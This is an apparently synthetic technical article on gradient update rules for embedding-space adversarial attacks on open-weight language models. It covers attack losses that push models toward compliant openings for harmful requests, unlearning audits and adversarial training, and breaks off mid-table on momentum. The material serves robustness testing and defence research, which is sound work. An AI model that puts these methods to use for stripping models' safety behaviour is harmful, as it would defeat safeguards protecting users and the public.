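# Signed, plain, momentum and norm-scaled gradient descent for optimising adversarial inputs to language models

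## What is optimised when a language model is attacked through its embeddings

An adversarial input is an input built to make a machine-learning model misbehave. The familiar attacks on language models change the wording of a prompt, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can instead change the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model first converts text into. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust these numbers over repeated rounds until the model produces a chosen response. Each round computes a gradient, and an update rule turns that gradient into a step. The choice of rule affects how many rounds an attack needs and whether it succeeds within its budget, so it also affects how robust a model looks when its developers test it.

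### From text to numbers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and passes each token's index to the model. The model's first layer holds a table with one column of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and it replaces each index with the matching column, called the token's embedding. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write this table as a matrix $W^E$ with $d$ rows, so a prompt of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in much of this research, $d$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries.

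The layers after the embedding layer work only on vectors, so they can also process a vector that matches no token. Embedding attacks depend on this.

The perturbation, the change that the attack optimises, comes in two forms. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of every token in the prompt. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) leaves the instruction unchanged and appends a few vectors after it. The optimisation problem has the same structure in both cases, so $\delta$ can stand for either.

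### The attack loss and its gradient

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. An attack picks a target response $y$ of $m$ tokens and tries to make it likely. The usual attack loss is the cross-entropy of that target:

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, \delta, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the original prompt. Suppose the target has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.05 and the loss is about 3.0. If the attack raises the second probability to 0.8, the product becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to about 0.9. (Many implementations divide by $m$, which changes the scale of the gradient but not its direction.)

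The target is typically just the opening of a compliant answer. This can be enough because, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a model that has begun an affirmative response tends to continue in the same vein. The loss measures how likely the opening is, so it is only a proxy for what the tester cares about, which is the text that follows. In their 2024 experiments, Schwinn and colleagues found that lower loss went with more toxic output on Llama 2, but also that attacks could overfit the target, lowering the loss without producing the intended behaviour.

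An embedding attack changes the input numbers and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training changes the weights and keeps the data fixed. The input gradient is the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the input numbers, with one entry for each. An entry of 3 means that raising that number by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. With twenty appended vectors in Llama 2 7B, the gradient has 81,920 entries, and a single backward pass computes them all.

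One round of the attack then goes as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the model takes the prompt's embeddings together with the current perturbation and outputs a probability for each target token.
2. The attack loss condenses these probabilities into one number.
3. The backward pass works back through the frozen layers and gives the input gradient.
4. The update rule turns the gradient into a step, and the perturbation moves. All the attacked vectors move at once.
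5. A stopping test decides whether to go round again.

The choice of which points in the run to check for success can change the result a good deal. Schwinn and colleagues ran the attack for 200 rounds on ordinary chat models and 2,000 on two models hardened with a defence known as circuit breaking. They had the model generate text at 20 evenly spaced points and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 worked. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that repeated checking of this sort raised the success rate for individual attacks on Llama 2 from 68.5% to 100%. Under such a test, an update rule that reaches a good point and then overshoots it still counts as successful, which it would not if only the final perturbation were checked.

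### Why not search over tokens?

An attacker restricted to real text has to minimise the same loss over whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are roughly $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that this is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) classes the task as a hard combinatorial problem. The gradient is of limited help because it describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is never a very small change.

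Small changes are always possible in embedding space. Xhonneux and colleagues report that their embedding attack takes ten steps, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known token-level attack, takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce one adversarial string. They estimate that their attack needs about 128 times less computation per adversarial example than even an earlier training method that used several tricks to speed up GCG.

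The continuous search is easier partly because it allows more solutions. Every real token string is also a point in embedding space, so if the appended vectors can be chosen freely, the lowest achievable loss can't be higher than the lowest loss over strings of the same length. However, the solutions seldom translate back into text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, a 2025 paper on attacking reasoning models, found that replacing optimised vectors with the nearest real token embeddings consistently removed the effect, because the distance to those embeddings was larger than the attack could tolerate. Gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest loss, because the loss surface is not convex, and different update rules can end up in different places.

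### Limits on the perturbation

Many attacks limit the length of the perturbation, as measured by a norm. Three norms matter here, and each gives a different length for the vector (3, −4).

| Norm | Definition | Length of (3, −4) | Nearest permitted point if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | Square root of the sum of squares | 5 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Maximum (ℓ∞) | Largest absolute value of any coordinate | 4 | (1, −1) |
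| Sum of absolute values (ℓ1) | Absolute values added up | 7 | (0, −1) |

The perturbation limit ε is the largest perturbation length the attack allows, measured in a stated norm. When an update exceeds the limit, projection moves the perturbation back to the nearest permitted point in Euclidean distance. The effect of projection depends on the norm, as the last column of the table shows. Under the Euclidean norm, projection shrinks the whole vector and keeps its direction. Under the maximum norm, it clips each coordinate separately. Under the sum norm, it subtracts the same amount from every coordinate's absolute value and sets any that would become negative to zero.

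The perturbation bound ε means very little unless its norm is stated. A perturbation with 4,096 coordinates of 0.01 each has a maximum norm of 0.01, a Euclidean norm of 0.64 and an ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of about 41.

The practice of limiting perturbations came from image classification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations around each image, chosen to capture what a person would see as the same picture. It searches this set by projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates update steps with projections back into the set. People don't see embeddings, so the limit needs a different justification in a language model. Xhonneux and colleagues limit the Euclidean size of each token's perturbation separately, to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of the model's token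 embeddings. The limit is presumably meant to keep the perturbed prompt close enough to the original that the model can sensibly learn to treat the two alike.

Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the optimised vectors, because they want to know the worst the model can do. Their attack therefore has no projection step, and the vectors can end up far from any the model was trained on.

### One input or many

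An individual perturbation serves one prompt. The attack minimises the loss for that prompt and discards the result afterwards. A universal perturbation $\delta$ has to work on a whole set of $N$ prompts, so the attack minimises the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(\delta)$$

and each step uses the mean of $N$ gradients. This is a harder target to hit, but the result tells a tester more, because the same vectors can then go in front of prompts that played no part in the optimisation or after them. Che and colleagues use only universal attacks for a related reason. Their test consists of multiple-choice questions, and a perturbation fitted to a single question could simply force out the right letter. One that raises the score across many questions is more likely to have uncovered knowledge.

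### Who can run these attacks, and why defenders do

The backward pass requires the model's weights, so embedding attacks are limited to the developer, anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Mistral, and anyone who steals a closed one. Commercial services generally accept only text, so an attacker can't submit embedding vectors to them. Different models also have different embedding spaces, so a perturbation found on one does not carry over directly to another.

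People who hold the weights can also retrain the model. Che and colleagues undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues found that their embedding attack needed less memory and fewer steps than fine-tuning, but a determined attacker can use either, and the embedding attack probably matters more as a tool for defenders.

One defensive use of embedding attacks is testing models. A search for bad prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model may behave, because it may miss the worst prompt. Che and colleagues argue for testing models under attacks stronger than users can mount, following the structural engineering principle that a building should withstand loads well beyond those it will carry. Across 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology, they found that the success of the embedding attack correlated with the success of text attacks.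 They could not establish a reliable correlation for jailbreaks, where they had only nine models.

Embedding attacks are also used in training. Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which an inner search finds the worst permitted perturbation and an outer loop adjusts the weights to withstand it. The inner search runs many times, so the compute it needs matters a great deal. Training on embedding attacks seems to protect against text attacks that were not used in training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested the chat model Zephyr-7B with 40 harmful requests under four kinds of text-based attack. The average attack success rate was 85.6% without adversarial training and 5% for a released model trained on embedding attacks. Their own method, which gives more weight to the hardest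 examples, brought it to 3.9%. Such training can also make a model less helpful. One of their Llama 3 variants reached 0% but answered only 65% of harmless queries. Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason for the transfer from embeddings to text, though their proof covers simplified linear transformers on regression tasks. An alternative that takes less compute skips the inner search and penalises the squared length of the input gradient during training, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes it as potentially weaker against targeted attacks.

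The third use, checking whether a model has really lost "unlearned" knowledge, is the most disputed. Schwinn and colleagues asked 55 questions of a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. It answered 3.6% correctly, against 34.5% for the original model, and embedding attacks raised its accuracy to as much as 30.9%. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that such attacks are too powerful to show whether a model has kept the knowledge. They forced models to output text that the models had never seen, including random strings of more than 400 characters from ten optimised vectors.

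The objection is decisive when the target contains the answer, as it did in their experiments. It has less force against the Harry Potter test, where the target was an affirmative opening without the answer. But that test's 30.9% result includes every question for which any of several attempts succeeded. Randomly sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question, with no perturbation, already gave 27.8%, so much of the apparent recovery may come from asking repeatedly. Attack success probably still gives some information about what remains in a model, since *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found it strongly correlated with a separate measure of leftover knowledge.

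In both testing and training, a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is, because the attack fails if the optimiser stalls. Schwinn and colleagues report in their 2023 paper that most defences for image classifiers turned out to be flawed, often under standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published. How an attack uses its gradient therefore affects how far its result can be trusted. From the same gradient, an attack can take a plain step proportional to the gradient, a norm-scaled step of fixed length along it, a signed step of equal size in every coordinate, a momentum step that accumulates past gradients, or an Adam step, which also rescales each coordinate by its own gradient history.

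## Plain, norm-scaled and signed steps

Three of the five update rules need only the current gradient and a step size. Write $g$ for the input gradient at the current perturbation $\delta$, with one entry $g_i$ for each of the $d$ numbers under attack. The rules are:

- Plain gradient descent: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\, g$
- Norm-scaled gradient descent: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$
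- Signed gradient descent: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(g)$

Here $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean norm of the gradient. The sign function maps each positive entry to 1, each negative entry to −1, and zero to zero. The rules have minus signs because the attack lowers the loss on a chosen target. Papers on image classifiers often use a plus sign because their attacks raise the loss on the correct label, but the rules are otherwise the same.

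A plain step depends on both the direction and the length of the gradient, while a norm-scaled step depends only on the direction. A signed step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so it usually points somewhat away from the line of the gradient. The signed and norm-scaled steps are each the exact solution to an optimisation problem, and the two problems differ only in how they measure the size of a step.

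### The best step under a limit

For a small step $s$, the gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss:

$$L(\delta + s) \approx L(\delta) + g \cdot s, \qquad g \cdot s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i s_i$$

This formula predicts that the loss will fall by $-g \cdot s$, the step's first-order gain. Doubling a step doubles this gain, so the formula alone puts no limit on the length of the best step. Since the formula holds only near the starting point, the usual fix is to cap the step's size at α. The best step then depends on which norm measures the size.

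Suppose the cap is on the maximum norm. Each coordinate can then move anywhere between −α and α regardless of the others, so the attack can deal with them one at a time. Moving coordinate $i$ by the full α against its gradient gains $\alpha |g_i|$, and no permitted move gains more. Doing this in every coordinate gives the signed step, and the total gain is α times the sum norm of the gradient. (A coordinate whose gradient is exactly zero gains nothing whichever way it moves, and the signed rule leaves it alone.)

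Under a Euclidean cap, a larger move in one coordinate leaves less room for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot s$ is at least $-\lVert g \rVert_2 \lVert s \rVert_2$, with equality only when $s$ points directly against $g$. So the best step is the norm-scaled one, and its gain is $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_2$.

A cap of α on the sum norm of a step limits the total movement across all coordinates to α. Each unit of movement in coordinate $i$ improves the loss by $|g_i|$, so the best step moves only the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient and improves the loss by α times that value.

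In each case the gain is α times some norm of the gradient, though not always the norm that capped the step. The norm that appears in the gain is the dual norm, defined as

$$\lVert g \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le 1} g \cdot v$$

which is the most that a step of size one can gain. Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues (2025), in *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization*, prove the result for every norm. They treat the step size as the radius of a trust region, meaning the neighbourhood within which an optimiser relies on its linear approximation.

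| Cap on the step | Dual norm | Best step | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm ≤ α | Euclidean | Norm-scaled | $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_2$ |
| Maximum norm ≤ α | Sum | Signed | $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_1$ |
| Sum norm ≤ α | Maximum | One coordinate moves | $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ |

Plain gradient descent is not in the table because it comes from a penalty on step length rather than a cap. It minimises $g \cdot s + \lVert s \rVert_2^2 / (2\alpha)$, so a steeper gradient gives a longer step. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) solves the same penalised problem for other norms. With the maximum norm in the penalty, the solution is $-\alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 \operatorname{sign}(g)$, which is a signed step multiplied by the sum norm of the gradient. This is the strict counterpart of plain gradient descent, and its steps shrink as the gradient does.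 *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the same version and notes that the step size can absorb the extra factor. That works for any single step, but the factor changes during a run, so a signed attack with a constant α is a different method.

These steps optimise the approximation, not the loss itself. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) shows that the difference is minor for small steps. The signed and norm-scaled steps each come within a term of order α² of the best possible step under their own cap on step size. Halving α therefore halves the gain but cuts the error to about a quarter.

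### One gradient through all the rules

In this example, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is (4, 1, −0.1, 0.01), which has a Euclidean norm of about 4.124 and a sum norm of 5.11.

| Rule | Step | Euclidean length | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−0.4, −0.1, 0.01, −0.001) | 0.412 | 1.701 |
| Norm-scaled | (−0.0970, −0.0242, 0.0024, −0.0002) | 0.100 | 0.412 |
| Signed | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.200 | 0.511 |
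| Signed, shortened to length 0.1 | (−0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 0.100 | 0.256 |
| Largest coordinate only | (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.400 |

At equal α, the signed step gains more than the norm-scaled step, but it is also twice as long. At equal Euclidean length, it gains only 62% as much. Moving along the largest gradient coordinate alone does nearly as well as the norm-scaled step, because that coordinate accounts for nearly all of the gradient.

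The ranking reverses if the steps have the same maximum norm. Stretching the norm-scaled step until its largest entry is 0.1 in absolute value gives (−0.1, −0.025, 0.0025, −0.00025). Its gain is then 0.425, compared with 0.511 for the signed step. So neither step is better in general, even on a linear loss.

The plain step has by far the largest predicted gain, mostly because it is the longest, but most of that gain can disappear if the loss curves. Suppose the loss in the example changes by $g \cdot s + 10 s_1^2$, which has the same starting gradient but curves upwards along the first coordinate. The plain step then lowers the loss by only 0.101, because it overshoots the lowest point in that coordinate, at −0.2. The norm-scaled step lowers the loss by 0.318 and the signed step by 0.411. A smaller α would prevent the overshoot here, but choosing α over a whole run is a separate problem.

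### What the sign discards

In the example, the first entry of the gradient is 400 times the last, but the signed step moves both coordinates the same distance. The last two coordinates account for half of the step's squared length but about 2% of its gain.

The signed step is also sensitive to small changes in entries close to zero. If the last entry changed from 0.01 to −0.01, perhaps through rounding error, the plain step would change by 0.002 in that coordinate and the norm-scaled step by about 0.0005. The signed step would change by 0.2, which equals the length of the whole step.

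The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector measures the total cost:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)}{\lVert g \rVert_2 \, \lVert \operatorname{sign}(g) \rVert_2} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\sqrt{d}\, \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The $\sqrt{d}$ is the length of a vector whose $d$ entries are all 1 or −1, so the formula assumes that no entry of the gradient is exactly zero. In the example, the cosine is 5.11 / (2 × 4.124), or 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. This matches the earlier 62% because the cosine is the ratio of the first-order gain from a signed step to the gain from a norm-scaled step of equal Euclidean length.

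How large the cosine is depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over its coordinates:

- If all entries have the same absolute value, it is 1 and the sign discards nothing but the overall length.
- If the entries look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, it is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, for any large $d$. A signed step then has to be 25% longer to match the gain.
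- If a tenth of the coordinates share the gradient equally and the rest are negligible, it is about 0.32.
- If one coordinate dominates, it falls to about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For one token of Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.016.

The last value is very poor, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about that size with the gradient, though with the wrong sign half the time. The signed step's cosine is always positive when the gradient isn't zero, so a short enough signed step lowers the loss.

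The cosine takes almost no computation to measure during an attack, and it is more useful than the general observation that signs are coarse. A low cosine doesn't show which rule is better, because the size of a gradient entry doesn't always indicate how far its coordinate should move. In the curved example above, a long move did the most harm along the coordinate with the largest gradient.

### From one signed step to many

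Bernstein and Newhouse trace the use of gradient signs in optimisation to RPROP, a 1993 training method by Riedmiller and Braun. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) brought the idea to the study of adversarial inputs. At the time, the standard way to find an adversarial image was an optimiser called L-BFGS, which required too much computation to run inside a training loop.

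Goodfellow and colleagues start from how computers store images. With 8 bits per pixel, an image loses any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier shouldn't change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Limiting the change in each pixel to some ε is a limit on the maximum norm. Under this limit, the step that most increases a linear approximation of the loss is ε times the sign of the gradient. They named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it takes a single step of the full permitted size. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) describes the permitted region as a box around the original image, with the attack landing on one of its corners.

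Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average absolute value $m$, the signed perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the perturbation's maximum norm stays at $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the signed step is exactly the worst permitted perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range. Under the same limit, a nonlinear network had an error rate of 89.4% on the full set of digits.

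*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that image networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The derivation of the signed step still holds for small enough α, but a tester who checks linearity along random directions could easily overestimate how large α can be.

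Versions of FGSM without the sign also appeared. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the Fast Gradient Value method, which uses the raw gradient. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) covers Fast Gradient L2, which divides the gradient by its Euclidean norm, and Fast Gradient L∞, which divides it by its maximum norm. Fast Gradient L∞ keeps the gradient's direction, unlike the signed step it is easily confused with. In the example above, it gives the stretched step, with a gain of 0.425.

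Goodfellow and colleagues tried adding the scaled gradient during adversarial training. Unlike the sign function, which is flat almost everywhere, the scaled gradient changes smoothly with the model's weights, so in principle training can account for how the attack will respond as the weights change. But the scaled gradient improved the model much less than FGSM did, and they suggested that its examples may have been too easy.

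A single large step uses the gradient at the starting point, which may no longer be accurate where the step ends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the signed step many times, recomputing the gradient each time. They changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step and clipped the result to the permitted box after every step. For a limit of ε levels, they used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps when ε = 16.

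They compared the methods on 50,000 images with Inception v3, a standard classifier. One step of FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest limit of two levels, but raising the limit barely helped until it reached 32. The repeated version was stronger at every limit below 48.

Kurakin and colleagues also reversed the goal, and this version is the closest ancestor of the embedding attack. Instead of raising the loss on the correct label, they lowered the loss on a chosen wrong one, which gives the update a minus sign:

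$$x \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\left( x - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\text{target}})) \right)$$

Mądry and colleagues then pointed out that repeated FGSM is essentially projected gradient descent, and the name PGD came to refer to the signed version. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still defines PGD with the sign included. However, the sign and the projection are separate choices, and an attack can use either without the other. Finlay and colleagues tested PGD with signed steps under a maximum-norm limit and with Euclidean steps under a Euclidean limit, alongside five other attacks. The signed version was strongest when they measured perturbations in the maximum norm, and the Euclidean version was strongest when they used the Euclidean norm. The ranking was the same for every image model and defence they studied, as the derivation would suggest.

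The embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues keeps the repeated signed step and drops the clipping. For appended vectors $e$, the update is

$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_e L)$$

They settled on the signed step after trying all five rules. The original reason for using the sign doesn't apply here, though. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because of how computers store pixels, and an attack with no perturbation limit has no norm to match. The sign therefore has to be justified by how well it optimises.

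### The criticism from image models

By 2021 most gradient attacks on image classifiers used the sign of the gradient, and two groups argued that this was a mistake. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) based their argument on the angle between the gradient and its sign. In their example the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and its sign is (1, 1), which points 33.7 degrees away. To first order, the change in loss is the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine of this angle, so the signed step changes the loss less than a step of the same length along the gradient.

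Their remedy is to replace $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ with the gradient itself, scaled up to the same Euclidean length:

$$\alpha \operatorname{sign}(g) \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha \sqrt{d}\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

This is a norm-scaled step with step size $\alpha\sqrt{d}$. For the gradient (4, 1, −0.1, 0.01) and α = 0.1, it raises the first-order gain from 0.511 to 0.825.

This is consistent with the proof that the signed step is best under a maximum-norm cap, because the new step breaks that cap. It moves the first coordinate by 0.194, almost twice α. There is usually no reason to forbid this in an image attack, because the limit that matters is on the whole perturbation, and one coordinate can move a long way before reaching it. Cheng and colleagues are right that a per-step cap of α is needlessly strict for image attacks, at least until clipping begins to distort the steps.

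They also tried a second version to reduce the clipping. It sorts the coordinates by gradient size, smallest first, picks the one at a chosen rank, and scales the whole gradient so that this coordinate moves by exactly α and those with larger gradients move further. The best rank was around 120,000 out of 268,203 against ordinary models, and 200,000 against adversarially trained ones. Because they chose these ranks on models that also appear in the results, the figures for this version are probably somewhat better than they would be on other models.

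Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 images, ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels and a limit of 16. Every method succeeded close to 100% of the time on the model that supplied the gradients, but their success rates differed on other models. Images made on Inception v3 with repeated signed steps fooled four other classifiers 22% of the time on average. The equal-length gradient step raised this to 33%, and the rank-based version to 41%. When the attack already used momentum, the equal-length step made almost no difference.

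These gains provide little evidence about embedding attacks, which don't carry over directly between models. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant. Its attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label, and it measured success on the three models that supplied the gradients, which is closer to optimising a target response. For an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step, dropping the sign raised success modestly, by an average of 3.7 points with the equal-length step and 6.8 with the rank-based one.

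Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, object that signed steps can take only eight directions in two dimensions. Four of those require a gradient entry of exactly zero, which is rare. The count is also a poor guide for language models, where a single token with 4,096 coordinates has $2^{4096}$ sign patterns. The cosine between the signed step and the gradient is a better measure, and it is fairly high when the gradient is spread evenly across coordinates. Yuan and colleagues either multiply the raw gradient by a constant, which is plain gradient descent with a carefully chosen step size, or train a small network to pick the multiplier for each image and step. They report higher success than signed attacks both on the model under attack and on others, but the trained network makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from following the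 raw gradient's direction.

### Why equal step sizes are not equal steps

Cheng and colleagues compared signed and unsigned steps of the same Euclidean length. Using the same α in every rule would not generally make the steps equally long. α multiplies the gradient in the plain rule, is the Euclidean length of the step in the norm-scaled rule, and is the distance that each coordinate moves in the signed rule.

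The difference is very large in embedding space. A signed step with α = 0.001 moves each of a token's 4,096 coordinates by 0.001, so the token moves a distance of 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064. Twenty tokens together move 0.001 × √81,920 = 0.286. These distances stay the same however steep or flat the loss is, as long as no gradient entry is exactly zero, whereas the length of a plain step is proportional to the size of the gradient.

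| Rule, with α = 0.001 and twenty tokens | Distance if the gradient has length 0.1 | Distance if the gradient has length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Norm-scaled, whole perturbation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Norm-scaled, each token separately | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Signed | 0.286 | 0.286 |

The signed step is 286 times as long as the norm-scaled step for the whole perturbation. If a tester ran both attacks with a step size of 0.001 for a few hundred rounds and the signed attack did better, the reason might be only that the norm-scaled attack had barely moved the perturbation.

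The size of a plain step also depends on whether the implementation sums or averages the loss over the target tokens. For a target of 20 tokens, averaging makes plain steps 20 times smaller but doesn't change norm-scaled or signed steps.

Image researchers already set a separate step size for each norm. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) used 0.05 for both sum-norm and Euclidean steps and 0.003 for maximum-norm steps, on small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. The maximum-norm step size is the smallest of the three, but a signed step of 0.003 on such an image has a Euclidean length of about 0.17, more than three times that of the Euclidean step.

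### Scaling each token or the whole perturbation

When an attack changes several tokens, "norm-scaled" can mean dividing the whole gradient by its norm or dividing each token's gradient by its own norm. Suppose the gradient (4, 1, −0.1, 0.01) belongs to two tokens with two coordinates each. The first token's gradient, (4, 1), has norm 4.12, and the second's, (−0.1, 0.01), has norm 0.10.

With α = 0.1, scaling the whole perturbation moves the first token by almost 0.1 and the second by only 0.0024. Scaling per token moves each by exactly 0.1. This increases the total length of the step from 0.1 to 0.141, but the first-order gain rises only from 0.412 to 0.422 because the second token's gradient is small. Per-token scaling is the best step when each token has its own cap, and whole-perturbation scaling is best when the tokens share one cap.

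Plain and signed steps are the same whether the attack handles the gradient whole or in pieces. Dividing each piece by its own norm gives the signed rule when the pieces are single entries, because an entry $g_i$ has length $|g_i|$, and $g_i / |g_i|$ is its sign. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* derives a related block-wise form of signed descent from a maximum norm taken over blocks of coordinates.

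Per-token scaling therefore sits between the other two. It discards the differences in gradient size between tokens but keeps the proportions within each token, while the sign discards both. A signed step of 0.001 moves twenty tokens of Llama 2 7B as far as a norm-scaled step of 0.064 if each token is scaled separately, or 0.286 if they are all scaled together.

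## Momentum and Adam

Momentum and Adam use gradients from earlier steps as well as the current one. This can help when successive gradients disagree, but it also makes an attack's first few steps behave differently from its later ones, which matters a lot if the attack has only ten steps.

### Heavy-ball momentum

Heavy-ball momentum keeps a vector $m$ with one entry for each number under attack. In the form given by Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, each round shrinks $m$ by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient, and steps along the result:

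$$m \leftarrow \mu m + g, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha m$$

The momentum vector $m$ starts at zero, and a typical μ is 0.9. With this value and a constant gradient $g$, $m$ takes the values $g$, $1.9g$, $2.71g$ and so on towards $10g$, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The tenth step is about 6.5 times as long as a plain step. Over the first ten rounds, momentum moves the perturbation by about 41 times $\alpha g$, compared with 10 times $\alpha g$ for plain descent.

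As with signed and norm-scaled steps, testing momentum against plain gradient descent at equal α also compares different step lengths. Dividing α by ten for momentum makes the long-run steps equal, but over the first ten rounds momentum then covers only 41% of the distance that plain gradient descent does, so no single correction works for both short and long attacks.

If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, $m$ takes the values 1, −0.1, 0.91, −0.18 and so on, and settles at ±1/(1 + μ), or about ±0.53. Momentum therefore roughly halves a gradient that changes sign at every step, while it multiplies a steady one by ten.

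Momentum is useful when the loss forms a narrow valley. Suppose the first coordinate's gradient alternates between 1 and −1 as the perturbation jumps from wall to wall, while the second coordinate's gradient stays at 0.1 along the floor. In each round, plain descent moves ten times as far across the valley as along it. With momentum, the move along the floor eventually becomes almost twice as long as the move across.

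Momentum can overshoot the minimum. On the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$, starting at δ = 1 with α = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, momentum reaches the minimum at zero in five rounds, while plain descent is still at 0.59. But $m$ is then about 2.6, which carries δ on to −0.60 by round nine. Overshooting matters less if the attack checks for success along the way.

### Taking the sign of the accumulated gradient

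Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, combined momentum with repeated signed steps on image classifiers. Their method is MI-FGSM, short for momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. For a chosen target, its update is

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_1}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(m)$$

Dividing each gradient by its sum norm before accumulation affects how much each round counts, even though the sign later discards the overall scale. Dong and colleagues added this step because they saw gradient sizes vary between rounds, and they say that any norm would do. Suppose that after the first round the whole gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size and one coordinate's gradient changes sign. With μ = 0.9, that coordinate reverses direction at once if the gradients are normalised, but otherwise keeps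 moving the old way for another 22 rounds.

It also matters whether the sign is taken before or after accumulation. The table shows one coordinate with μ = 0.9, assuming the sum norm of the whole gradient stays constant so that the division can be ignored. The coordinate's gradient is 3 in the first round and −1 afterwards.

| Round | Gradient | Accumulate, then take the sign | Take the sign, then accumulate |
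|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −α | −α |
| 2 | −1 | −α | +0.1α |
| 3 | −1 | −α | +1.09α |
| 4 | −1 | +α | +1.98α |

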